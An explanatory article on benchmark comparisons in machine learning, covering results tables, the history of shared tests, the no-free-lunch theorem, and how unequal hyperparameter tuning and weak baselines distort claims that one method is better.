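# What benchmark comparisons show about new machine learning methods

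## How new methods are compared on benchmarks

A machine learning method is a procedure that builds a program from examples, such as photographs labeled with the objects in them, instead of from hand-written rules. The resulting program, called a trained model, can make predictions about new cases. Few new methods come with a mathematical proof that they work better than older ones, so researchers support them with experiments. They run the new method and some older ones on the same data and report the scores in a table.

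These tables look much alike. Each row is a method and each column is a dataset, usually a well-known one. Older or simpler methods, called baselines, fill the upper rows, and the new method is usually at the bottom. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, a history of AI research, note that authors print their own scores in bold to show that they have reached the state of the art, meaning the best score anyone has reported. The tables have also grown. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, counted by hand the experimental results in the tables of the 50 most-cited computational linguistics papers of each year from 2014 to 2023. Three quarters of the recent papers held between 100 and 300 such numbers, and the rest held up to 1,000. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis regard this as an obsession.

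### The parts of a benchmark

Each column of a results table stands for a benchmark, a fixed task with its own training data, test data and way of scoring, which many researchers use to compare methods. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, which fixes what the model has to predict; a dataset, split for training and evaluation; a metric, which turns the predictions into a number; and a public leaderboard, which ranks the entries by that number. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues, includes a social condition that this list leaves out. Under its definition, a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only once a community of researchers adopts them as its shared way of comparing methods.

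The standard teaching example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s. The learning problem is to look at a small image and decide which digit, from 0 to 9, somebody wrote in it. The usual version, according to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 28 pixels by 28. The digits came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had taken its training images from Census Bureau employees and its test images from high school students. The makers of MNIST shuffled the two groups together and split them again, so that training and test data came from the same mix of writers. The metric is accuracy, the share of test images that a model labels correctly, or the other side of the same coin, the test error. Yann LeCun, one of the makers, kept an informal leaderboard on a personal web page. These are some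 of its rows as they stood in February 1999:

| Method | Test error (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 12.0 |
| K-nearest-neighbors | 5.0 |
| Two-layer neural network, 300 hidden units | 4.7 |
| Two-layer neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 4.5 |
| Two-layer neural network, 300 hidden units, deskewing | 1.6 |
| LeNet-5, no distortions | 0.95 |
| LeNet-5, distortions | 0.8 |
| Boosted LeNet-4, distortions | **0.7** |

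A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. K-nearest-neighbors finds the training digits most similar to the new one and copies their label. The LeNet entries are neural networks designed for images, and they came from LeCun's own group, so the leaderboard was also the group's own results table. Deskewing straightens slanted digits beforehand, "distortions" means adding warped copies of the training images, and boosting combines the answers of several networks. On 10,000 test images, an error rate of 0.7% is 70 mistakes, and the entry just above it made 80. Current methods get about 99.87% right, and researchers consider MNIST solved. By mid-2026, models had come close to the maximum score on most of the leading benchmarks, according to Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*.

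### From a method to a score

The number in a method's row comes from a model that has been trained. About the simplest example of training is the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised in 1957. As *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes it, the machine read an image of 20 by 20 pixels, multiplied each pixel by a coefficient and added up the results. It put the image in one class if the sum was positive and in the other class if it was not. Whenever it misclassified a training image, it corrected the coefficients, which researchers now call parameters. A large modern network has billions of parameters, but training still consists of adjusting them step by step to reduce the errors on the training data.

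Researchers hold back part of the data, called the test set, and measure performance only on it, because a low error on the training data proves little. A program that stored every training image with its label would make no mistakes on those images but could be useless on any others. Moritz Hardt summarizes the practice in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems: "Anything goes on the training set. Rank models on the test set."

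The score itself is an average. Take a trained model $f$ and a test set of $n$ examples, each consisting of an input $x_i$ and its correct answer $y_i$. The test error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for a single prediction: on MNIST, 1 for a wrong digit and 0 for a right one. Nobody cares about those 10,000 digits for their own sake, though. The quantity of interest is the expected error $R(f)$, the average penalty over all the digits that might come from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give conditions under which $\hat{R}(f)$ is a good estimate of $R(f)$. The test data must be independent of the model, the examples must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions can suffice, depending on what one wants to infer.

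Researchers must choose some of a model's settings, called hyperparameters, before training. Examples are the number of hidden units (internal computing elements) in a network and the learning rate, which is how large a correction to make at each step. In the 1999 leaderboard, going from 300 hidden units to 1,000 lowered the error from 4.7% to 4.5%. Researchers usually try a number of settings and keep the one that works best. The number they try, or the computation they spend on trying them, is their tuning budget. If they chose settings by test score, they would be using the test set to build the model. The usual advice is to choose settings using a separate portion of the data, called the validation data, and to save the test set for the final measurement.

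Chance also affects benchmark scores. Training a neural network typically starts from random parameter values and goes through the training examples in random order. Both come from a random number generator, and a starting number called the seed determines its output. If a researcher runs the same method twice on the same data, with the same hyperparameters but different seeds, the two runs produce different models, usually with slightly different scores.

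The rows of a results table are labeled with methods, but the numbers are results from trained models. "Two-layer neural network" is a method, and the 4.7% is the error of one network trained with it. The method also includes more than its name suggests: the architecture (the layout of the network), the training algorithm, the preparation of the data and the way of choosing settings. Straightening the digits cut the error of the 300-unit network from 4.7% to 1.6%, a far bigger gain than came from more than tripling the number of hidden units, yet "two-layer neural network" describes all three entries equally well.

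The field's convention makes it easy to confuse a method with the model it produces. As Liao, Taori and colleagues describe it in *Are We Learning Yet?*, researchers evaluate a trained model on a test set and count the method as a contribution if the model improves on the relevant baselines. The model's score can be enough for someone who only wants to use that model. But a hospital or a company that picks a method for its own data will train a new model with it and won't use the one that was scored.

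### Where the practice came from

For about three decades, most artificial intelligence research did not use benchmark tables. Researchers supported their approaches with demonstrations on toy problems, such as puzzles or simulated worlds of blocks, and with predictions. In 1957, for example, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The field's main funder, the US military research agency now called the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), gave leading researchers large grants with few conditions. Koch and Peterson quote a history commissioned by DARPA, which says that program managers in the 1980s judged progress by the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at presentations. When researchers failed to deliver the systems they had promised, the funding ended.

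Speech recognition had an especially poor reputation among funders. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. In 1985, with a small budget, the DARPA program manager Allen Sears proposed a contest to measure what the agency was getting for its money. The grant would go to the team whose program transcribed the most words correctly in recordings that were new to it, and every team had to share its methods. Charles Wayne, another program manager, organized the first contest in 1987, between a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model from the firm BBN Technologies. Linguists had dismissed the statistical approach as "dumb engineering," according to one of its builders, but to general surprise it came out slightly ahead. The next year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical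 approach won clearly. Accounts differ on who deserves credit for the contests. The chapter *Datasets* names Wayne as the originator, while Raji and colleagues give a leading part to Fred Jelinek at IBM.

This arrangement became the common task framework, in which competitors work on the same prediction task using public training data with the correct answers attached, and a referee runs each entry on test data. Without it, as *ML scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes, a person looking for a better algorithm has to collect papers, go to workshops, ask experts for suggestions and re-implement every candidate. Funders liked being able to plot progress over time. Researchers came to accept the framework too, and the computational linguist Kenneth Church recalled that people who had at first objected to two tests a year ended up testing their own systems every hour.

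Machine learning got its shared data from David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, who began collecting datasets for experiments and put them online in 1987. The collection grew into the UCI Machine Learning Repository. Pat Langley, who worked in the field at the time, recalled that researchers adopted it quickly because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier findings. DARPA's contests had a referee, but researchers who downloaded a UCI dataset had all of it, including the test answers, and scored their own methods. The results tables in published papers come from this practice of self-scoring.

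ImageNet greatly expanded the scale of the practice. About 49,000 online workers labeled its photographs, and from 2010 to 2017 it was the basis of a yearly competition whose best-known task was to sort images into 1,000 categories. A neural network's win in 2012 helped turn most of the field to deep learning. Researchers now get benchmark data from repositories such as Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML, which *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) lists along with UCI's.

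### Why researchers trust a shared test

Shared tests replaced much of the quarreling between rival schools of researchers. Church and Hestness (2019) recall in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that each school in computational linguistics had its champions, and reviewers gave high marks to papers from their own school and low marks to the rest. Few papers in the field had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but most did ten years later. Scores on common data gave rival schools evidence that did not depend on who presented it, and let a newcomer with an unfashionable idea win an argument, as the BBN team had done.

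To be compared, methods had to be tested on the same data, since similar data was not enough. Before NIST published a standard collection of face images in the 1990s, only a few face recognition algorithms had results on any common database, and NIST reported that there was no way to make informed comparisons among the algorithms. The chapter *Datasets* argues that machine learning could not rely on each laboratory collecting fresh data by a published procedure, a practice closer to that of other sciences, because even a very careful repetition of the procedure shifts the scores too much for meaningful comparison between laboratories.

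The same chapter explains why the table takes this form. Researchers use real data to reassure readers that they did not make up examples to suit the algorithm. They use famous datasets so that readers will not suspect them of hunting for one on which the method happens to do well, and several datasets from different fields to suggest that the method is general. Each choice answers an objection that a reviewer might raise, and together they make the table much better evidence than a demonstration on a toy problem.

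A benchmark comparison shows that a model from method A made fewer errors than a model from method B on particular test sets, by a particular metric. Readers usually draw the broader conclusion that A is the better method. Freiesleben and Zezulka give a general formula in which measured scores imply a conclusion only when combined with further assumptions.

A results table shows that a new method is better only if six conditions hold. The metric must capture what "better" means in the claim. The baselines must have been tuned as carefully as the new method. The gap must be larger than other seeds, or another sample of test examples, could have produced. The new method must still lead under a different but equally reasonable choice of datasets. The scores must not be inflated by years of choosing methods by their results on the same test set, or by test questions in the training data. And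 the benchmark must be similar enough to the real problem that a lead on the benchmark implies a lead on the problem.

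## What it means for one method to be better than another

The sentence "method A is better than method B" can express several claims, and the same experiments can support one of them and count against another. The narrowest claim is about two trained models: one makes fewer errors than the other on data from a single source. The test error $\hat{R}(f)$ in a results table, also called the empirical error, is only an estimate of what this claim is about, the expected error:

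$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X), Y)].$$

Here $P$ is the probability distribution of the source, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples from the source, and $\ell$ is again the penalty for a single prediction. For two models $f_A$ and $f_B$, the claim is that $R(f_A) < R(f_B)$.

A claim about methods needs a second average. Write $A(S, r)$ for the model that method A produces from the training set $S$ with seed $r$. The expected error of the method is

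$$\bar{R}(A) = \mathbb{E}_{S,r}\,[R(A(S, r))],$$

the average over training sets of a given size and over seeds. One training run supplies a single draw from this average. Researchers who repeat a run with new seeds on the same training data learn how much the seed matters, but not how much the training set does. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, recommended a test that runs each algorithm ten times, partly because it directly measures the variation that comes from the choice of training set.

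The value of $\bar{R}(A)$ also depends on the effort spent searching for good hyperparameters. A method with many sensitive settings may do badly at its defaults and very well after a long search, so a claim about methods is incomplete unless it includes a tuning budget or an amount of computation. "A is better" can also be a broader claim that A does better across a whole family of problems, or it may simply mean that a particular person should use A for a particular purpose.

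### How the winner changes with the claim

In an invented example, two methods learn to read handwritten digits. At default settings, method A has test errors of 2.0%, 4.1% and 4.4% across three random seeds, and method B has 2.9%, 3.0% and 3.1%. The researchers then try 50 settings for each method. Later they repeat all of this on a harder dataset, where A's average error is 9.0% and B's is 6.1%.

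| What the researchers compare | A (%) | B (%) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained model each, first seed, default settings | 2.0 | 2.9 | A |
| Average over three seeds, default settings | 3.5 | 3.0 | B |
| Average over three seeds, best of 50 settings | 2.4 | 2.7 | A |
| The same, averaged over both datasets | 5.7 | 4.4 | B |

Every row is a correct comparison. A company choosing between the two models in the top row for a product should take A's, even if a lucky run produced it. A hospital that will retrain every month on its own records, with default settings and nobody checking the result, has more reason to choose B.

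Which of two real methods is better can also depend on the benchmark. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) compared a small image network, GoogLeNet, with a much larger one, ViT-B/16. The small network did better on the CIFAR benchmarks, which are small collections of images, and the large one did better on ImageNet.

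Methods can also be compared by training time instead of error. *How far away are truly hyperparameter-free learning algorithms?* (2025) compared training algorithms by time to target, which is how long each one took to bring a model to a fixed score, if it did so within the budget. It combined results from several workloads, each consisting of a model and a dataset to train it on, using the scoring rule of the AlgoPerf benchmark. This rule divides each algorithm's time on a workload by the fastest time on that workload. A curve then shows, for every ratio, the share of workloads on which the algorithm came within that ratio of the fastest time, and the area under the curve is the algorithm's overall score.

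An algorithm's score therefore depends on its rivals. Suppose that P needs 10 hours on one workload and 30 on another, while Q needs 20 hours on each. P's ratios are 1 and 1.5, Q's are 2 and 1, and P scores higher because its average ratio is lower. Now add a third algorithm that finishes the second workload in 8 hours and never reaches the target on the first. P's ratios become 1 and 3.75, and Q's become 2 and 2.5. Q now scores higher than P, although neither has changed. (This assumes that the curve runs far enough to include all these ratios.)

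Claims about a family of problems raise the same difficulty even when everyone measures error. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) gives the highest average accuracy across datasets as one possible definition of the best algorithm. But a single dataset with large differences between methods can determine which has the best average, as the harder one does in the invented example, so some researchers combine the rankings from each dataset instead. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (2026) applied several such rules to the same results for 20 models on 111 datasets. The Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for places, ranked AutoGluon, ResNet and LightGBM highest, while the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from head-to-head results, ranked CatBoost, AutoGluon and ResNet highest.

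Researchers also have to say which problems belong to the family. In principle, they could average $\bar{R}(A)$ over a distribution of problems, just as $R(f)$ averages over a distribution of examples, but nobody has defined that distribution. In *Rethinking Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) argue that without a defined population of datasets, it is unclear what a comparison on a few real datasets measures. They quote Dietterich, who described how to conduct such experiments properly as "perhaps the most fundamental and difficult question in machine learning."

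### From a score to a conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a way to track how much a conclusion adds to the measurements. Their general formula is

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured scores of a set of models $F$, $A$ is a set of assumptions (not a method, in this formula), and $I$ is the conclusion. They adapted the idea from educational and psychological testing, where an examiner goes from a score on some puzzles to a judgment of general ability, and perhaps from there to a hiring decision. They ask researchers to state the intended conclusion, list the conditions under which it would follow, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Usually this takes several rounds.

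Most conclusions combine a few standard steps, and each step has its own conditions:

| Step | What it connects | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | A score or rank on the test set, with the expected error or rank on the same source of data | The test data are independent of the model, are independent draws from one distribution, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | Results on one benchmark, with results on other relevant benchmarks | Performance is robust across related problems and data; scores on one metric are informative about other metrics |
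| Conceptualization | Results across benchmarks, with performance on the task itself, such as recognizing images | The learning problem captures the task; the data represent its classes; the metric reflects success at it |
| Decision | Performance on the task, with a choice for some purpose | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups, and has no harmful effects on the wider system |

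Freiesleben and Zezulka also describe an inference from the best scores so far to the limits of what anyone could predict, but comparing methods does not require it. An inference can hold for the ranking of methods even when it fails for their scores, as has largely happened with ImageNet.

In the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, researchers submitted 160 models that predicted outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as their school grades, from a long-running survey of more than 4,200 families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best model for grades scored 0.19. When the organizers resampled the test data, a different model ranked first for grades more than half the time. The scores therefore don't establish that the winning model would also be the best on other test data, but they do support the conclusion that all the entries predicted grades poorly,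 which doesn't depend on their ranking.

The conceptualization step can fail because of a metric that looks harmless. The ImageNet competition let a model make five guesses per image and counted the answer as correct if the official label was among them. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph of a miniature schnauzer sitting on a street. A model that guesses "miniature schnauzer," "tiger," "pirate," "shovel" and "fan" is counted as correct. A model that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign is counted as wrong, although all its guesses are plausible.

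When a method is used to make decisions, whether it is better than another also depends on the costs of different mistakes. Energy companies use weather models to predict sun and wind so that they can arrange backup from fossil fuels. Failing to predict a windless evening may cost a company far more than a false alarm, so the model with the lowest average error may not save it the most money.

The three generalization conditions are not enough to compare methods, because they concern only the test data, not training. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that the conditions already support conclusions about whether particular learning algorithms yield models with lower expected errors. But a researcher could satisfy all three with a perfect test set of a million images and only one lucky training run of method A. The result would establish that $R(f_A) < R(f_B)$ for those two models but leave $\bar{R}(A)$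 and $\bar{R}(B)$ largely unknown.

### Internal and external failures

Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 papers that criticized evaluations in fields from computer vision to recommender systems, and sorted the complaints into failures of internal and external validity. They distinguish a learning problem, which is a specific dataset with a specific metric, from a task, which is a problem that people describe in words, such as "classify images." Many learning problems can represent the same task. A failure of internal validity makes the comparison unreliable on the learning problem itself. A failure of external validity means that the comparison holds there, but its result doesn't carry over to the task or to other learning problems.

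The internal failures are differences in implementation, faulty test sets, overfitting from repeated use of a test set, and inadequate baselines. The external failures are datasets and metrics that do not match the task, and hasty comparisons with human performance.

BLEU, an automatic metric that compares machine translations with human reference translations, has failed both internally and externally. The internal failure is that researchers often left some of its parameters unspecified, and changing these could shift a score by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation dataset, only 0.14 points separated first place from second. A standard software library for computing the score can fix this inconsistency. The external failure is that human judges sometimes rank translations differently from BLEU, which would remain a problem even if everyone computed BLEU identically.

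This list includes inadequate baselines, but Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions don't cover them, since they do not require that each model represent its method fairly. Even for specialists, it is not obvious what counts as one method. Liao and colleagues give an example from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. An algorithm called PPO replaced an older one called TRPO and got better results, but PPO's code also contained several refinements, such as a better choice of starting values, that had little to do with its central idea. Other researchers later tested the algorithms with and without these refinements. PPO did better when both algorithms had the refinements and when neither did. But TRPO with the refinements outperformed PPO without them, and adding the refinements helped more than switching algorithms did. PPO was better than TRPO as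 a package, and its central idea was roughly better too, but the difference in ideas explained less than half of the improvement.

External validity also covers two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a particular method keeps its advantage on another problem. ResNet, for example, beat VGG, an older network, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The second is whether progress on one problem generally goes along with progress on another, across all methods. A strong general correlation makes it more likely that a new method's lead will carry over but cannot guarantee it, because two benchmarks might agree about nearly every method and still disagree about the new one. Papers usually provide little direct evidence of whether a lead carries over. In a sample of 103 papers from major conferences between 2016 and 2021, Liao and colleagues found that more than 65% tested on three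 datasets or fewer.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Some researchers have concluded from a theorem in Wolpert (1996), *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, that no method can be better than another in general. Wolpert proved that for any two methods, there are in a certain sense "as many" possible problems on which the first has the lower error as there are on which the second does, counting only errors on inputs that were not in the training data.

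A world with three possible inputs is enough to show how it works. Each input has a correct label, 0 or 1, so there are $2^3 = 8$ possible problems. The training data reveal that the label of $x_1$ is 0 and the label of $x_2$ is 1. Two of the eight problems fit these data:

| | $x_1$ (seen) | $x_2$ (seen) | $x_3$ (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One possibility | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The other possibility | 0 | 1 | 1 |

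A method that predicts 0 for $x_3$ is right in one case and wrong in the other. So is a method that predicts 1. If the two cases are equally likely, the expected error of either method is $\frac{1}{2}\cdot 0 + \frac{1}{2}\cdot 1 = \frac{1}{2}$, the same as for a coin toss. Nothing changes if the training data show different labels for $x_1$ and $x_2$, so every method also errs half the time on average over all eight problems. The same holds for any finite set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ with two possible labels, as long as the training data leave some inputs out:

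$$\frac{1}{2^{|\mathcal{X}|}}\sum_{g} \mathrm{err}(A, g) = \frac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every method } A,$$

where the sum runs over all possible labelings $g$ and $\mathrm{err}(A, g)$ is A's error rate on the unseen inputs. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) illustrates this by plotting each classifier's performance over all possible problems. The curves have different shapes, but the area under them is identical.

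The theorem also applies to choosing a method by its test results. In cross-validation, researchers hold back parts of the training data in turn, test several methods on those parts, and keep the method with the fewest errors. Anti-cross-validation, a deliberately absurd alternative, keeps the method with the most errors, yet it does just as well when averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, adds that contests with hidden test sets rest on an assumption about which problems are likely, which hardly anyone discusses because everyone shares it.

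Most of the dispute is about the averaging. Giving all eight problems equal weight assumes that the label of $x_3$ is independent of the labels of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Even with a million inputs, a method that had seen every label but one would have no information about the last. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, therefore regard the uniform average as an assumption that learning is impossible. Under that assumption, all methods are equally good because none of them can learn anything.

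Wolpert replies that the uniform average is a mathematical tool and not a belief about the world. Pointing out that real problems are not uniformly distributed is not enough to show that A is better, because some non-uniform distributions favor A and others favor B. Averaged over all possible distributions of problems, the methods are again equal. Wolpert concludes that anyone who prefers A must give a reason to think that the actual distribution favors it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this only moves the uniform average from problems to distributions of problems, and that Wolpert is the one who must justify using it there.

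The equality result counts against a particular method only if somebody can defend the equal weights, though the fact that the world is not uniform doesn't favor any particular method either. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep a weaker statement that needs no weights. They say that any method that uses only the data does badly on some problem where another method does well, so no method is best on every conceivable problem. In the three-input world, for example, a method that answers 0 for $x_3$ fails whenever the right answer is 1.

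Real problems are a tiny and unusual part of the conceivable ones. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Almost no random string of bits has a program much shorter than itself, and fewer than one in 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more. Real datasets compress very well because they contain regularities, which methods can exploit. In one experiment, Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained networks designed for photographs on these images. The networks still predicted well, although the images had no meaningful spatial pattern. Goldblum and colleagues also combined GoogLeNet and ViT-B/16 into a single method that favors the simpler network as long as it fits the data, and this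 method did well on both small and large datasets.

Wolpert responds to such arguments that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about which problems are likely. That is correct, but there is evidence for this assumption and none for the uniform one. A related result supports the same conclusion for optimization, the search for the input with the best value. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, note that if all problems in a set are equally likely, the algorithms tie exactly when the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling which input gets which value in any of its problems always produces another problem in the set. Sets of practical problems are unlikely to have this property, since nearby inputs in such problems tend to have similar values and shuffling destroys that similarity.

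The theorem implies that researchers cannot infer by logic alone that a method that leads on some problems will lead on others. They need evidence that the problems are alike in ways that affect the methods' performance. The theorem does not show that all methods are equally good on the problems people actually have, and Wolpert explicitly denied claiming this in 1996. One method could still beat another on every problem anyone will ever care about.

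## Weak baselines and unequal tuning

A results table can show a clear winner among equally good methods just because the researchers tried more hyperparameter settings for one method than for another and reported the best score of each.

### The best of n tries

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, showed how to calculate the size of this effect. Suppose that a researcher picks $n$ settings at random, trains a model with each, and keeps the one with the highest score on the validation data. Let $V$ be the score of a single random setting and $V_n^*$ the best of the $n$ scores. The best score is at most $v$ only if all $n$ scores are at most $v$. The settings are independent draws, so the probabilities multiply:

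$$P(V_n^* \le v) = P(V \le v)^n.$$

The expected best score weights each possible score by the probability that it turns out to be the best:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,[P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n].$$

Take an invented method whose accuracy depends on the setting and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 70% and 80%. Then $P(V \le v) = (v - 70)/10$, and the formula, with an integral in place of the sum, gives

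$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = 70 + 10 \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

| Settings tried | Expected best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 |
| 2 | 76.7 |
| 10 | 79.1 |
| 50 | 79.8 |
| 100 | 79.9 |

If the method is entered under two names, with 2 tries for one and 50 for the other, the second name's best score is 3.1 points higher on average. It is also higher 96% of the time, because the best of all 52 tries is among its 50 with probability 50/52. This advantage can hide a real difference between methods. A rival whose scores ranged from 72% to 82% would be 2 points better, but with only 2 tries its best score would average 78.7%, which is lower than the original method's average with 50.

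If settings differ in how well they work, the model from the long search really is better, but the method is not.

In this example, going from 1 try to 10 adds 4.1 points, and going from 10 to 50 adds only 0.7, so leaving a baseline untuned lowers its score far more than giving it half the tuning budget. With other methods, the best score can keep rising for hundreds of tries if only a few settings work well.

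Dodge and colleagues found the same dependence on budget in real comparisons. In one, they trained models to sort sentences into five classes by how positive or negative they were. With fewer than 10 tries, logistic regression, a simple linear method, had higher expected accuracy than a convolutional neural network. With more tries the network overtook it, and after 50 tries each, the network's best score was 40.5%, compared with 39.8% for logistic regression. In another, they compared three ways of feeding word representations into a classifier. The simplest was best for budgets under 2 hours, a newer one for budgets between about 6 hours and a day, and an adjustable version of the newer one for budgets such as 10 days. Three research groups with different computing budgets could therefore honestly report different methods as the best.

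Readers can rarely correct for unequal tuning, because papers leave out the necessary information. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 random papers with experiments from a 2018 conference on language processing. About three quarters gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% said how many settings were tried and 8% gave the ranges searched. Unequal tuning doesn't cast doubt on a win by the method with the smaller budget, since more tuning would only have helped it. But when the method with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both.

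Plotting the expected best score against the number of tries needs no extra experiments, since researchers can estimate $P(V \le v)$ from the scores of a search they have already run. But Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate Dodge and colleagues proposed is too low on average. It effectively draws from the observed scores with replacement, so the same setting can come up twice, and a repeat cannot raise the maximum. With observed scores of 70, 75 and 80, it puts the expected best of two at 77.2. Averaging the maximum over all pairs of different settings, as Tang and colleagues recommend, gives 78.3. In their simulations, based on real tuning results for sorting documents, the biased estimate from 25 settings wrongly put a simpler network ahead of a more complex one for budgets of 20 tries or more.

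### How a baseline becomes weak

Unequal tuning can arise without bad faith, because researchers repeatedly adjust and rerun a new method while developing it, then run the baselines at the end. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, call more extensive tuning of the new method "nearly unavoidable during model development." The imbalance also affects comparisons of optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training.

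In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024) distinguish "nerfing," where researchers pick a competitive baseline but under-tune it, from "baseline hacking," where researchers seek out weak or old baselines. They think nerfing can happen by accident, but they classify baseline hacking as deliberate. One of their examples of baseline hacking is the announcement of the language model Claude 3, which used GPT-4 as a baseline although the stronger GPT-4 Turbo was available.

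Researchers can also choose weak baselines innocently, because the baselines carry over from earlier papers. Suppose the first neural network for some task beats a badly tuned older method. The next papers compare their networks only with that network, and each one beats the last. All of them may still be worse than the older method would be with proper tuning. *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) describes this pattern and cites a 2009 analysis of document search, which concluded that the improvements reported in many papers "don't add up."

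Baselines can also be weak because their scores are copied from earlier papers. Those scores may have been produced with a smaller budget or older code, and others may since have got much better results from the same method. Copying saves computation, and it looks neutral because the baseline's inventors may have produced the score themselves. A baseline's score can also be too low whether it was copied or rerun, as critics have found in work on reasoning in language models.

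Finally, a table can lack a trivial baseline that readers need to interpret the other scores. A program that predicts patients' moods from their phone data may look impressive compared with guessing the average mood of all patients. The useful baseline is to guess each patient's own usual mood. If the program can't beat that, the phone data haven't improved the predictions.

Researchers sometimes catch a weak baseline in their own work. Lafrance (2026), in *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities*, tested one classification procedure on 95 datasets of images, sound, text and other data. An early version of the benchmark showed gains of 41 percentage points over an untuned linear classifier on three audio datasets. Lafrance then added XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, and tuned it with 50 tries. The tuned XGBoost recovered most of the apparent gain from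 the same data.

### Old methods with new tuning

Melis and colleagues studied language models, which at the time were mostly networks that read a text one word at a time. The standard design was the LSTM, from 1997. Two newer designs, the Recurrent Highway Network (RHN) and NAS, which was found by an automated search, had much better reported results. Melis and colleagues tuned all three with the same automatic program and the same limits on model size. The program ran about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs. The table gives perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. All the models have 24 to 28 million parameters.

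| Design | Published perplexity | Perplexity after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

All three designs improved, but the older LSTM improved by 10.7 points and the newer two by 3.2 and 4.3, which moved the LSTM from last place to first. Melis and colleagues estimated that differences above 1.0 were larger than chance would explain. The LSTM also scored best on a second dataset. On a third, the designs were nearly tied, and one previously published RHN result was still better than any of theirs, probably because Melis and colleagues trained their models for only about a tenth as long. They could not rule out that their setup favored the LSTM. Still, their results show that the LSTM scores in earlier tables were far below what the method could do, so those tables did not establish that the newer designs were better.

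Results for image generation were less one-sided. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network produces images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones. The many proposed variants differ in how they score the two networks during training. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven variants on four datasets, using the same network design for nearly all of them and trying 100 random settings for each. They then retrained the best version of each variant with 50 different random seeds. The experiments would have taken almost seven years on one graphics processor.

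No variant was best on every dataset, and a "bad" variant with a large tuning budget could beat a "good" one with a small budget. Lucic and colleagues also reported no evidence that any variant consistently outperformed a version from the original GAN paper. Their averages make that conclusion look too strong, because a variant called WGAN scored better than the original version on all four datasets. The difference was small on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8, where lower is better) and large on photographs of faces (41.3 against 55.0). Generous tuning reduced many of the differences between GANs, but some remained.

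Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues collected 18 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018, each of which proposed a neural network for recommending items such as products or films to users. Using the original code and data, they reproduced the results of 7. They then added simple baselines, such as recommending what similar users liked, and tuned each one by trying 35 settings on each dataset. Six of the seven networks often lost to these baselines. The seventh clearly beat them but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

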